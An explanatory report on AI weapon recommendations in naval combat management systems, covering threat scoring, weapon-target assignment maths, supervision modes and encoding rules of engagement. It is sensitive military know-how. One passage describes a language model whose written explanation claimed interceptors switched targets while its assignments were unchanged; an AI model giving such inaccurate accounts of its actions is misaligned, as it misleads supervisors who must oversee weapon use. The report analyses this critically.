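# AI Weapon Recommendations in Combat Management Systems: Rules of Engagement and Human Supervision

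## What does a combat management system do, and who decides to fire?

A combat management system (CMS) is the software that connects a warship's sensors, displays and weapons and supports the crew's decisions. It combines data from radars, sonars and cameras into one picture of the sea and air around the ship, and passes firing data to guns, missiles and decoys. *Role of cognition in a future naval combat management system* (Ponsford, 2018), a report for Canada's defence research agency, describes a CMS as an aid to thinking whose core functions are to observe, analyse and act. The best-known example is Aegis, which the US Navy first deployed in 1983 aboard the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. Others include Tacticos, from Thales in the Netherlands, and Saab's 9LV.

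Newer versions also rank the engagement options, which are the possible responses to a target: firing a particular weapon at a particular time, giving a warning, or holding fire. The recommendation is the option or ranked list shown on screen to the supervisor, the person with authority to approve, reject, change or stop what the system proposes. Navies expect the supervisor to keep the choice within the rules of engagement. How much of the choice the supervisor really makes varies widely, even on the same ship within a few hours.

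### One contact, from detection to assessment

Suppose a frigate is escorting merchant ships through a strait when its radar picks up something flying low from the coast. Software first separates real echoes from the clutter that waves, rain and birds produce. Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, an official account of Aegis, reports that machine learning now speeds up this filtering, which helps most against small drones. On American ships, operations specialists work at the consoles. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026) makes them responsible for the radars, identification equipment and displays, and for evaluating what they see and making recommendations to their seniors, which people in the operations room did long before software did.

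The software then tracks the contact by linking successive echoes, adding reports from other sensors, and keeping a single file with the contact's position, course and speed. In Aegis, a component named Command and Decision does this merging. Errors in tracking affect every later step, so the crew has to catch bad merges, such as two tracks for one aircraft or a track that has jumped from one aircraft to another. *Division Officer Training*, an older set of US Navy training notes, puts a tracking supervisor in charge of the sailors who follow air and surface contacts and holds that supervisor responsible for the accuracy of the contact information.

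To identify the contact, the software compares its track with known air routes, any reply from the aircraft's transponder (a radio device that answers an electronic query), and the radar signals the aircraft gives off. It then proposes a label such as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile, which an identification operator accepts or changes. Somebody may also call the aircraft by radio, but our contact does not answer.

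Threat evaluation means estimating which detected objects are dangerous, how dangerous they are and how soon they will be a threat. Much of this is geometry, which software does well. It can calculate how fast an object is approaching, how near it will pass and how long it will take to arrive. Motive is harder for software to assess. The crew may know that a coastguard aircraft flies this route every morning, or that a warning came in overnight, but the software can use that information only if somebody has entered it.

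The software forms its recommendation during weapon assignment, the matching of available weapons to targets. It works out which weapons could reach the contact in time and which the ship should keep for something else. Two accounts of Aegis differ on who then chooses. In Watermolen's account, operators select the weapon while the software calculates timing and intercept points. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, said in The War Zone's interview *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* that the system itself pairs weapons with targets and shows the operator probabilities or the reasons behind the pairing. Both accounts can be right, because the crew can set the system either way. A US military specification for ship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, calls for chapters on manual, semi-automatic and automatic pairing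 of threats with weapons, and on pairing when equipment is damaged.

The decision to fire belongs to the supervisor. Okerman (2019), in *This is the TAO…*, found that the tactical action officer on the carrier USS John C. Stennis was at the centre of the operations room, managing the flow of information, with the ship's self-defence as the primary job. Captains commonly delegate authority to fire to such an officer for the length of a watch. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) divides the sequence into 28 functions. A person or a machine nominates an engagement option, ranks the target's priority, works out the time available and selects an attack. The function "verify rules of engagement" comes after these, immediately before the order to fire. Software can also apply the rules earlier and remove options before anyone sees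 them, which changes the choice the supervisor faces.

After the order to fire, software handles nearly everything, including launch timing, guidance and in-flight corrections. But some of the human actions that made the shot possible happened much earlier. *Battle Group Operations*, an older US Navy training slide, states that no weapon can fire from the lower weapon postures until operators move the system into a more "tactical" mode. Part of the decision to fire may therefore be made hours before the contact appears.

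The last function is assessment. The software registers whether the track has vanished, slowed or turned away, and the crew judges whether the threat is over or needs a second shot. Johnson and colleagues stress that these functions overlap and repeat. A crew with six contacts may be at a different point in the sequence with each.

### Rules of engagement and the law behind them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military or political authority that set when, where, against whom and how a force may use its weapons. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), written by American military lawyers, uses the official US definition of ROE as directives that "delineate the circumstances and limitations" under which forces start or continue combat. It lists controlling the transition from peacetime to combat operations as one of their purposes. The rules aboard a frigate can therefore change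 overnight without any change to the ship, crew or software.

Rules of engagement are separate from the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customs that bind every party to a war. They may be stricter than that law but not more permissive. In wartime, the law generally lets a frigate attack an enemy warship on sight, but a government that wants to keep the war small can issue a binding order to its frigates to hold fire unless the enemy shoots first. An order to sink fishing boats that take no part in the fighting would be unlawful, whoever issued it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's US Standing Rules of Engagement require commanders at all levels to issue rules that comply with the law of armed conflict.

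Under these rules, a hostile act is a use of force against the ship or those it protects, such as when a patrol boat opens fire on the frigate. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. For example, the same boat might ignore repeated warnings, uncover its missile launcher and turn towards the frigate. Hostile intent is much harder to put into software because it has to be inferred from behaviour, while a hostile act is usually plain to see.

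Under the US standing rules of engagement, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so a captain facing an incoming missile does not have to ask headquarters before responding.

Positive identification is the level of certainty about a target's identity that the rules require before an attack. Suppose the rules for our strait require two independent signs that an aircraft is military. The contact emits a radar signal typical of a fighter, which counts as one. Its transponder is silent, but an airliner's transponder can fail, so the crew does not count silence as the second. The crew therefore lacks positive identification and may not use it as grounds for an attack.

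Self-defence can still be a reason to fire if the aircraft keeps approaching, and busy waters make the decision harder. The legal scholar D. P. O'Connell, quoted in a 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article, wrote that neutral ships and aircraft have an especially firm right of passage in limited wars, and that positive identification becomes a problem in precisely those circumstances.

### Recommending, firing unless stopped, and attacking alone

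In approval mode, also called human in the loop, the system acts only after a human approves, so nothing fires if the supervisor hesitates. In veto mode, or human on the loop, the system acts unless a human stops it, so it fires even if the supervisor hesitates. Calabrese uses the naval term for this, command by negation. At a still higher level of autonomy, the weapon picks and attacks a target with nobody in a position to intervene.

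In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a human chooses the target, or a specific group of targets, before activating it. The weapon is autonomous if it chooses the targets itself after a human activates it. By this test, a weapon in veto mode is autonomous even though a person supervises it, and US policy treats it the same way. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, uses a definition that expressly includes "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems", which an operator can override. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* reproduces this definition.

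Software that only recommends is decision support. The directive covers only weapon systems, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that decision support and weapon systems should be discussed separately, because a sound criticism of one often does not apply to the other. For example, a planning aid can mislead its user even though it cannot launch anything.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), however, that the directive's test concerns who selects and engages the target, whatever the system is made of. Software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike could therefore meet the test without carrying a warhead. The argument is strong for a CMS in veto mode but weaker for one in approval mode, where a person must act before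 anything fires, unless that approval has become a formality. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, and Bondar and Mande want the new text to cover such software.

One ship can hold all three kinds. Under the American specification, manuals should describe to crews the manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes for each of the ship's main missions, from air defence to shore bombardment. Work explains that Aegis has an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle, and that it can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Calabrese says that Aegis could in theory run fully autonomously, and that how far it does so depends on how much the crew trusts it. He speaks for the manufacturer, but his remark fits the design. The same software can count as a different kind of system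 depending on its setting and whether anyone is watching it.

A munition can supply the third kind by itself. Work's example is the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s, which flew towards an enemy ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, began searching for a target. The US Navy never used it in combat and has since retired it. On a cruiser carrying both Aegis and that missile, Aegis could have recommended a shot at one aircraft and switched to automatic fire against a raid, while the ship could also have launched a missile that would find its own target over the horizon. The label "autonomous" or "human-controlled" therefore has to apply to a particular weapon in a particular mode rather than to the whole ship.

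### From written rules to learned models

The idea of a machine recommending actions for a human to order is older than Aegis. Research traces it to SAGE, the American continental air defence network of the late 1950s, which generated tracks from many radars and highlighted the defences within range of each target. Operators then gave the order. The US Navy began work on a smaller, related system for ships, the Naval Tactical Data System, in 1956.

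The automation of the 1980s followed rules that engineers and officers wrote in advance. Each rule set conditions, such as a contact above a certain speed, on a certain heading, with no friendly reply, and the system responded when a track met them. Johnson and colleagues place such programs in a first wave of AI, from the 1970s to the 1990s, which could reason but not learn. In their second wave, from the 2000s, programs learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data but reason poorly. Programs in a third wave, which is only now beginning, should adapt to context. A supervising officer can read the condition that triggered a written rule but cannot check a learned model's output this way.

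Wood and colleagues describe the same progression in military decision support generally, from elaborate decision trees in the 1970s to models trained on data and, lately, large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Companies advertise language models for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining a situation in ordinary prose. These tasks don't include choosing a missile, but a fluent explanation beside a recommendation could well affect how readily a tired officer accepts it.

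### What navies field in 2026

Automatic defensive fire is old and widespread. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, lists Aegis and the Phalanx close-in gun among systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human triggering each shot. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* counted at least 30 countries in 2015 with defensive systems that had human-supervised autonomous modes, on land and at sea. Conventional software that pairs weapons with targets is also in service.

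Machine learning has advanced furthest in sensing. Aegis uses it to filter radar data, and Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reported in October that five American destroyers are to receive AI for spotting ships. That helps with the first steps of the sequence but not with the choice of weapon.

Beyond this, the evidence is limited to pilots and plans. FedTech's *WEST 2026: Reevaluating the Navy's AI Journey* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the US Navy was piloting AI tools for decision support and for managing "kill webs", networks that link many sensors to many weapons. The service's chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said he was "not satisfied" with progress. FedTech's *WEST 2026: DECK Will Turn Navy Ships Into 'Learning Systems'* (2026) reported that the Navy was also deploying a kit that gathers data aboard ships for retraining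 AI models. Eckstein's *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (2023) described decision aids being developed for a single combat system across the fleet, and two years later Watermolen described that unification as still in progress. Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for AI to reduce confusion in missile defence.

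The boldest statements concern the maritime operations centres, the headquarters from which the US Navy directs its fleets. Two senior officers described them differently in April. Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza said that AI will anticipate an adversary and recommend courses of action, as quoted in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026). Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner said that AI was already active in three capabilities at the centres, including generating courses of action, according to *The Navy's AI Playbook* (ExecutiveBiz, 2026), a trade-site article relaying another outlet's report. The two accounts could both be true if the rollout is partial. A course of action for a fleet commander is a plan for moving forces, and staffs usually have far longer to examine one than a frigate's crew has with a missile on the way.

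The Navy's July 2026 strategy for an "AI-first" fleet, summarised in *Wash100 Award Winner Hung Cao Signs Navy Data and AI Weaponization Strategy* (Host, 2026), is also a plan. None of these announcements describes a ship in service on which a learned model ranks the weapons. Contractors do pitch targeting at machine speed, but *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (Babick, 2026) finds the pitch largely irrelevant to a destroyer's second-in-command, who needs to know whether the software will keep working without a satellite link and whether sailors will rely on it without giving up their own judgement.

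## How does the software rank weapon options?

The software first scores how much each contact matters, a step called threat evaluation. Weapon assignment then looks for the plan that leaves the least danger overall. The arithmetic is simple, and many bad recommendations come from the numbers that sensors and people feed into it.

### Scoring the threat

To score the threat from the silent contact approaching our frigate in the strait, the software starts with the distance, speed and course on the contact's radar track, so a fast aircraft that will pass far away scores low. A hostile label raises the score, while a friendly one normally takes the contact off the list of targets. The score can also rise if the contact descends and turns towards the convoy, or fall if it keeps to a known air route.

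A simple way to combine these inputs is to scale each from 0 to 1, multiply it by a weight and add the results. Johnson and colleagues, who matched AI methods to their 28 engagement functions, chose linear regression for judging how urgent a threat is and for ranking threats. Linear regression is a weighted sum whose weights come from past data. One of their criteria was whether a person could follow how a method reached its answer. Their choice is a reasoned suggestion, because they scored the methods by their own judgement rather than from tests.

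If a contact is labelled wrongly, the software can recommend the wrong action even when every later step works correctly. Suppose an airliner's transponder has failed and an operator accepts the software's proposal to label the aircraft hostile. Threat evaluation gives it a high score, weapon assignment finds a suitable missile, and the check against the rules of engagement starts from the hostile label. The supervisor then gets a strong recommendation to engage the airliner. Running the calculation again won't help, because each run uses the same label. The opposite error is just as bad, because a missile labelled neutral may never reach the list of targets, leaving it with no weapon assigned.

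A single score can also hide uncertainty about whether a contact is hostile. A contact might score 6 because it is certainly hostile and moderately dangerous, or because it would score 10 if hostile and there is a 60% chance that it is (10 × 0.6 = 6). A program that works with averages gives both contacts the same score. The supervisor needs to know which case applies, because in the second there is a 40% chance that the missile is going towards somebody harmless. Johnson and colleagues want operators to see how uncertain a recommendation is for much the same reason.

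### The assignment problem

Threat scores become the target values in a problem that researchers have studied since the 1950s, the weapon-target assignment problem. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard version, which is to choose the assignments that minimise

$$\sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

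Here $j$ indexes the targets and $i$ the types of weapon. $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, or how much it matters to stop it. $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one weapon of type $i$ destroys target $j$, so $1-p_{ij}$ is the probability that the target survives that weapon. The software chooses only $x_{ij}$, the number of weapons of type $i$ sent against target $j$. Each $x_{ij}$ must be a whole number, and the total for each type cannot exceed the stock on board.

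The product ($\prod$) multiplies together a target's chances of surviving each weapon sent at it. The sum ($\sum$) adds up the value expected to survive across all targets. This total is the expected remaining threat, and lower is better.

Suppose two targets have values of 10 and 6, and the ship has one weapon A and one weapon B. Weapon A succeeds with probability 0.8 against the larger threat and 0.6 against the smaller. Weapon B succeeds with probability 0.7 against the larger and 0.3 against the smaller. The obvious plan sends the better weapon at the larger threat:

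10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.7 = 2 + 4.2 = 6.2

Swapping the weapons gives

10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.4 = 3 + 2.4 = 5.4

The swap is better because weapon B is nearly as good as A against the larger threat but much worse against the smaller one. The best plan therefore does not always assign the best weapon to the biggest threat. An officer who expects that pairing could easily mistake the correct recommendation for an error, which is a good reason to show both totals.

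The best plan also depends heavily on the values assigned to the threats. If threat evaluation had scored the smaller threat at 3 instead of 6, the best plan would be to send both weapons at the larger one. That leaves 0.6 + 3 = 3.6, compared with 4.2 for the swap. So relabeling one contact can change which weapon the software assigns to another.

Multiplying the survival chances assumes that whether one weapon misses doesn't affect the chance that the next one will. Norkin (2026) states this assumption explicitly in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*. If one decoy fools both weapons, the assumption fails, and the second shot adds much less protection than the formula predicts.

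### Finding a plan in time

Two weapons and two targets allow nine possible plans, including those that hold back one or both weapons, and a person could check them all. Ten weapons and ten targets allow about 26 billion plans, and twenty of each allow a 27-digit number. The software also can't choose a target for each weapon separately, because the benefit of a second shot at a target depends on the first.

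In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed that assigning weapons to targets is an NP-complete problem, so no known method can solve every large case exactly in a practical amount of time. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that existing exact methods could not handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods solved cases with up to 80 of each exactly, and came very close to the best plan for 200 of each within a few seconds.

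Exact methods can now solve much larger problems than before. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, solved in seconds problems that had previously taken hours, and their method scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, still call exact methods impractical for large real-world cases. But one frigate facing a handful of contacts is a far smaller problem, so computing time is probably no longer the main obstacle for a single ship and a fixed set of targets. Planning is harder across several ships with poor radio links, or when the tactical picture changes every few seconds.

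Heuristics are shortcuts that find a good plan quickly without guaranteeing the best one. A well-known heuristic, maximum marginal return, assigns weapons one at a time, always choosing the pairing that removes the most threat. In our example, it first assigns weapon A to the larger threat, which removes 8. It then assigns B to the smaller one, which removes 1.8, because a second shot at the larger would remove only 1.4. This leaves 6.2, the worse of the two plans above.

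Other heuristics start from a complete plan and try to improve it. Ahuja and colleagues use a search that exchanges weapons between targets, and here a single exchange reaches 5.4. Genetic algorithms combine and alter whole plans and keep the better ones.

Mammadov and colleagues designed their method for several platforms at once. Each platform bids for a target according to how much threat its own weapons would remove. The platforms then compare bids and keep those that do not conflict, so no ship needs a full list of the other platforms' weapons. They also keep radio traffic low, because transmissions can reveal a ship's position.

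The software solves the problem again as the situation changes. In a shoot-look-shoot sequence, the ship fires, the crew and sensors check the result, and the software plans again with the remaining weapons and targets. Norkin shows that a given number of shots has the same chance of success whether a ship fires them together or one after another. If there is time to check each result, firing in sequence saves weapons because the ship fires again only after a miss. For example, two shots with weapon B at the larger threat succeed 91% of the time either way, but the sequence uses 1.3 weapons on average instead of two.

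The best sequence also depends on the goal. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) prescribes one firing policy for clearing an attack as fast as possible or by a deadline, and a different one for making ammunition last. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) explain in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* that frequent re-planning can also make assignments swing back and forth. If two plans are almost equal, a small fluctuation in the radar data may change the recommendation while the supervisor is still reading it.

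### Ammunition, time and harm to others

The standard formula counts only the remaining threat, so it would assign the last missile to a minor target if that lowered the total even slightly. A captain also cares about how much ammunition will be left, how long each option takes, what collateral harm it might cause and whether the crew can still change the plan afterwards. Designers can combine all of these into one weighted score or show the crew the trade-offs.

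Mammadov and colleagues account for ammunition with a weighted score, adding the cost of each weapon fired to the remaining threat and minimising the sum. If each shot adds 2 points, the swapped plan in our example scores 5.4 + 4 = 9.4, which beats firing only weapon A at the larger threat, at 8 + 2 = 10. If each shot adds 3 points, the swapped plan scores 11.4 against 11, so the software recommends leaving the smaller threat alone, even though the targets and weapons are the same.

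Norkin describes the alternative. The software solves the problem repeatedly with different limits on spending, and keeps every plan that no other plan matches or beats on all counts at once. Mathematicians call this set the Pareto frontier. If we judge our nine plans by weapons used, remaining threat and the larger threat's chance of survival, five stay on the list:

| Plan | Weapons fired | Expected remaining threat | Chance the larger threat survives |
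|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| A at the larger threat, keep B | 1 | 8 | 20% |
| A at the larger, B at the smaller | 2 | 6.2 | 20% |
| B at the larger, A at the smaller | 2 | 5.4 | 30% |
| Both at the larger | 2 | 6.6 | 6% |

The swapped plan leaves the least remaining threat, but it gives the larger target a 30% chance of getting through. If that target is heading for a crowded ferry, the captain may well prefer another plan. Norkin's model can include this preference as a cap on the chance of missing a particular target. A 25% cap for the larger target rules out the swapped plan and makes the obvious pairing the best remaining option.

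The software can also treat time as a weight in the score or as a limit. A limit excludes any weapon that would arrive too late, however good its score. Among the rest, a faster option may leave time for a second attempt, while a slower one may leave time for another radio call.

Collateral harm is the hardest factor to handle with a weighted score. Somebody has to decide how many points a damaged merchant ship is worth in the same units as missiles, and whatever the figure, a large enough gain on other factors will outweigh it. Designers may therefore prefer to enter some rules of engagement as hard limits, which no gain can outweigh.

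The standard formula also handles reversibility badly, because it scores each plan as though it were final. A plan that keeps a choice open earns no extra points. After a warning, the crew can still fire if there is time, but after firing a missile, it may be unable to call the weapon back. A loitering munition can often be called off. A designer can add points for reversibility, but deciding how many is another judgement.

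When the software shows trade-offs, each extra criterion tends to lengthen the list of plans, because a plan can stay on it by doing well on one criterion. Computers can handle a long list. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) addresses a version of the problem with two goals, stopping targets and saving weapons, and notes that such problems usually need an answer within a few seconds. But a supervisor with half a minute can't read forty plans, so the software has to decide which to list first, and that again means weighting the criteria. A sensible compromise is probably to show the recommended plan beside two or three alternatives that differ in ways the supervisor would care about.

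### Who sets the weights, and who can see them?

Engineers choose the structure of the score and usually its starting values. A commander might set the importance of each defended ship before a mission. The mathematical papers mostly take target values as given without specifying who sets them, although those values determine which ship gets protected first.

Autenrieb and Ostermann, who work at the German Aerospace Center, describe a typical score that weights a target's distance, relative speed, threat level and importance to the mission. They call such weights brittle because a set that suits one situation may fail in another. In their formula as printed, a higher threat value raises a target's score, and the software minimises the score. That would steer interceptors away from the most dangerous targets, unless lower values on the threat scale mean greater danger. The error may be only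 in the printed formula, but an officer who sees the pairings on a screen would have no way of noticing a similar error in the code.

Sometimes nobody aboard has set the priorities. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes a British research project that linked AI aids for weapons, navigation, engineering and damage control on a simulated warship. The companies that built the aids were concerned that the system had no single source for the mission's priorities. Some aids therefore inferred them from other settings, such as the state of damage control, so two recommendations on the same screen could be based on different priorities.

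Lockheed Martin says the Aegis operator can see probabilities or the reasons behind a pairing, but that covers only part of the ranking. From a displayed 0.7, the crew can see how likely a weapon is to work, but not the penalty for using it or the value given to a tanker nearby. Nobody can review such figures with a missile on the way, so the review has to happen before the watch, preferably with worked cases like the table above. The weights amount to a policy on what to protect and what to risk, so the commander who answers for that policy has a better claim to set them than the programmer.

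### Rules, optimisers, learned models and language models

Very different kinds of program could produce a ship's weapon recommendations. In *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, Tate and Cooke (2024) considered several as ways to settle conflicts between AI aids, and asked how fast and explainable each would need to be.

Rule-based recommenders, the kind used in 1980s automation, are easy to trace and always give the same output for the same inputs. They are weak in situations their rules don't cover, such as a damaged launcher during an attack from two directions.

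An optimising recommender searches for the plan with the best score, as in the assignment problem. It can handle combinations that nobody listed beforehand, and investigators can rerun it afterwards with the same inputs. However, if a weight in the score is badly chosen, the plan it recommends will reflect that error. This older approach is still an active area of research, with work by Norkin, by Mammadov and colleagues, and by Bertsimas and Paskov.

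Learned recommenders often use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and comes to favour those that earned a reward. People still have to define the reward, so the system reflects human preferences, but the crew can't see them as easily. Training data is also scarce because, as Tate and Cooke point out, warships seldom repeat the same task and seldom face a serious attack. Training therefore has to rely heavily on simulation. When Johnson and colleagues scored eight methods for 28 functions, neural networks ranked first for none of them. Simpler methods ranked first, partly because people can follow them.

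The British project built a learned component, named CIAO, to rank conflicting advice. For example, it could arbitrate between a program that recommends weapons and one that recommends a safe course for the ship.

Language models are the newest type, and so far most of the interest in them is at headquarters level. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports that governments are increasingly considering using them to recommend courses of action to commanders. According to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), the US military's Maven Smart System already uses Anthropic's model Claude to help analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets.

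Autenrieb and Ostermann tested a language model on a problem much closer to the frigate's. In their simulation, ten interceptors defend three sites against ten incoming targets. At each decision point, the software writes the distances, closing speeds, threat levels and priorities into a prompt and sends it to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which returns a list matching interceptors to targets. Instead of numerical weights, the prompt contains written instructions to protect high-priority sites, favour short distances and keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. An officer could read these instructions far more easily than a table of weights, but their effect is harder to predict because nobody can calculate how much "prioritise" counts against "avoid frequent reassignments".

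The software checks the format of each reply, requests another if the reply is malformed, and uses a conventional optimiser after repeated failures. A correctly formatted reply can still contain a poor plan. The software also changes target numbers outside the valid range to the nearest valid number. A reply that named a nonexistent target 12 would presumably become an assignment to target 10, which is a worrying way to correct an error in a weapon system.

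According to the explanation in the paper's sample reply, two interceptors have switched targets to deal with the most urgent threat, but the list of assignments is identical to the previous one. The reply is only an illustration, and the mismatch may be a careless error, but it shows how a fluent explanation could mislead a supervisor about what the system is about to do.

In the simulation, all ten interceptions succeeded and each reply took one to two seconds. The conventional methods did about as well. The test was easy. The targets did not manoeuvre, the starting assignment could come from a conventional optimiser, and the prompt discouraged changes, so a model that changed very little could also have done well. Current models are far stronger than gpt-4o-mini, so the result is little guide to how they would perform.

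But even a much stronger language model would add little to pairing weapons with targets, because optimisers already solve that problem quickly and exactly. A language model could be more useful for handling information the formula leaves out, such as the warning that came in overnight. It might turn that warning into a proposed change to a target's value, which a person could check before the optimiser runs. Autenrieb and Ostermann also name combining the two approaches as future work.

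### STARTLE and SYCOIEA

The Royal Navy tested two early aids of this kind at sea in May 2021, on the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster, during Formidable Shield, a NATO missile-defence exercise off Scotland. One of them, STARTLE, made by the British company Roke, monitored the air picture and alerted operators to possible threats. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers had reported a £1 million contract to develop STARTLE and said its design was modelled on the conditioned fear response of mammals, in which an animal learns to react to a sign of danger before examining it.

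SYCOIEA, from the technology company CGI, carried out threat evaluation and weapon assignment. According to the UK government press release *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, it identified the nearest threat and the best way to deal with it. If "nearest" was meant literally, this test is cruder than the scores described above, since the nearest contact may be harmless.

Scott (2021), in *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'*, reported that both programs ran alongside the ships' combat management system, which BAE Systems had built to accept outside software. The British defence laboratory Dstl wanted to see how the programs performed in realistic conditions and to collect live data to improve them.

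The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) said SYCOIEA let teams identify missiles and choose a weapon faster than even the most experienced operator. A leading seaman on Lancaster said the software had helped him "outwit the operations room". Neither announcement gives error rates or false alarms, so the trial shows that the programs worked with real ships and sensors, but not how often they were right.

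Cooke and Tate, writing for Dstl in 2023, still called SYCOIEA a research demonstrator. It assessed whether tracks were threats and generated courses of action, which the operator could accept or veto, depending on the mode. By then its developers had extended it beyond air defence to threats from ships and submarines, and Dstl had connected it to the Intelligent Ship project's simulated warship. The tests with that warship used clean, simulated data, and Cooke and Tate wanted later tests to include incomplete and damaged data.

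It is less clear what happened to SYCOIEA and STARTLE next. In 2026 CGI was still advertising its work on "Maritime Combat Decision Aids" for warships, but didn't mention SYCOIEA by name. DE&S, the British defence ministry's equipment arm, has awarded BAE Systems a £285 million contract to maintain and modernise the Royal Navy's combat management systems, which already include threat evaluation tools. SYCOIEA's methods could enter service through this contract, but its announcement is not evidence that the navy has adopted them. There seem to be no public reports of STARTLE after the 2021 trial.

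## How do rules of engagement become limits the software can apply?

The ranking methods described so far order the options by how well they reduce the threat. Whether the ship may use any of them depends on the rules of engagement, which arrive as written orders. Somebody has to turn those sentences into conditions a program can test, and this works much better for some sentences than for others.

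### How the rules look on paper

Most real rules of engagement are secret. The *Operational Law Handbook* leaves out important parts of the US standing rules because they are classified. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is a published model, with a menu of rules that any country can use for training or real operations. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, from the US Naval War College, serves the same purpose.

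Cole and colleagues group their rules into numbered series. Series 11 covers a unit's self-defence, series 23 warning shots, series 31 the identification of targets and series 57 zones. Each letter within a series marks a prewritten option, and the options often range from a ban to a broad permission. Rule 23A prohibits warning shots, 23C permits warning shots to make someone comply with particular instructions, and 23D permits them generally. Many rules contain the word SPECIFY, where the drafter fills in a distance, an area, a weapon type or a nationality, so that the completed rule resembles a line in a settings file.

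If the rules don't mention an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. The handbook makes exceptions: ships keep their ordinary rights of navigation unless a rule restricts them, and direct fire (fire at a target the aimer can see) is also allowed unless a rule restricts it. The software therefore needs a separate default for each kind of action, because forbidding everything unlisted would block these exceptions.

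The rules also specify who may use them. In the handbook's sample operation, the force may use disabling fire, which damages a vessel's ability to manoeuvre without sinking it. But the operation's commander retains that rule, so a captain needs the commander's approval before using it. Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them, so software should offer an option only if every level of command above the ship has allowed it.

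Rules change during an operation through three kinds of message. A commander requests a change, a higher headquarters authorises or refuses it, and, if the change is authorised, a third message puts it into effect for the force, sometimes with extra restrictions. Each message repeats the complete list of current rules, so a ship needs only the latest one. After an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, American commanders in the Persian Gulf received revised rules that clarified their authority to protect their ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article.

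### What a program can test

Software is good at checking whether a position is inside a boundary or a number exceeds a limit, but poor at judging what someone intends or whether a result is worth the harm.

| Content of the rule | What software can test | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Whether the contact is inside the boundary | Whether it strayed in by accident |
| Weapon permission | Whether the rules allow this weapon here | Whether a milder response would do |
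| Authority level | Whether the right commander has released the rule | Whether to release it |
| Harm ceiling | Whether the estimated harm exceeds a set figure | Whether the estimate is believable |
| Positive identification | Whether the required signs are present | Whether the signs are misleading |
| Hostile intent | Whether known warning signs are present | What they mean together |
| Necessity | Whether the crew has tried a warning | Whether another warning could work |
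| Proportionality | How much harm to expect | Whether that harm is excessive |

Identification rules are easy for software to apply because they can be expressed as a count. Rule 31C lists thirteen means of identification, including visual sighting, transponder replies and flight path, and the drafter chooses how many the crew needs. But the count is reliable only if the evidence is accurate. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. People made those errors, and a program that counts their reports would repeat them.

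Limits on civilian harm are also easy to encode. A commander can forbid any attack that would foreseeably harm civilians, or only those expected to harm more than a certain number. Cole and colleagues note that these limits don't generally apply in self-defence, so the software has to distinguish self-defence from other uses of force.

According to the rules of engagement, no checklist can establish hostile intent. Their warning signs include aiming weapons, coming within range and failing to answer a radio call. In a narrow strait, a fishing boat with a broken radio can show the last two signs just by heading home. The software can report the signs, but a person has to decide whether an attack is imminent.

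Proportionality has two meanings, and a program with a single field for it would conflate them. In self-defence, it means using no more force than the threat requires. In an attack during armed conflict, it means the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A small warning shot could satisfy the self-defence test, while a large missile could satisfy the armed-conflict test if the target is important and no civilians are near.

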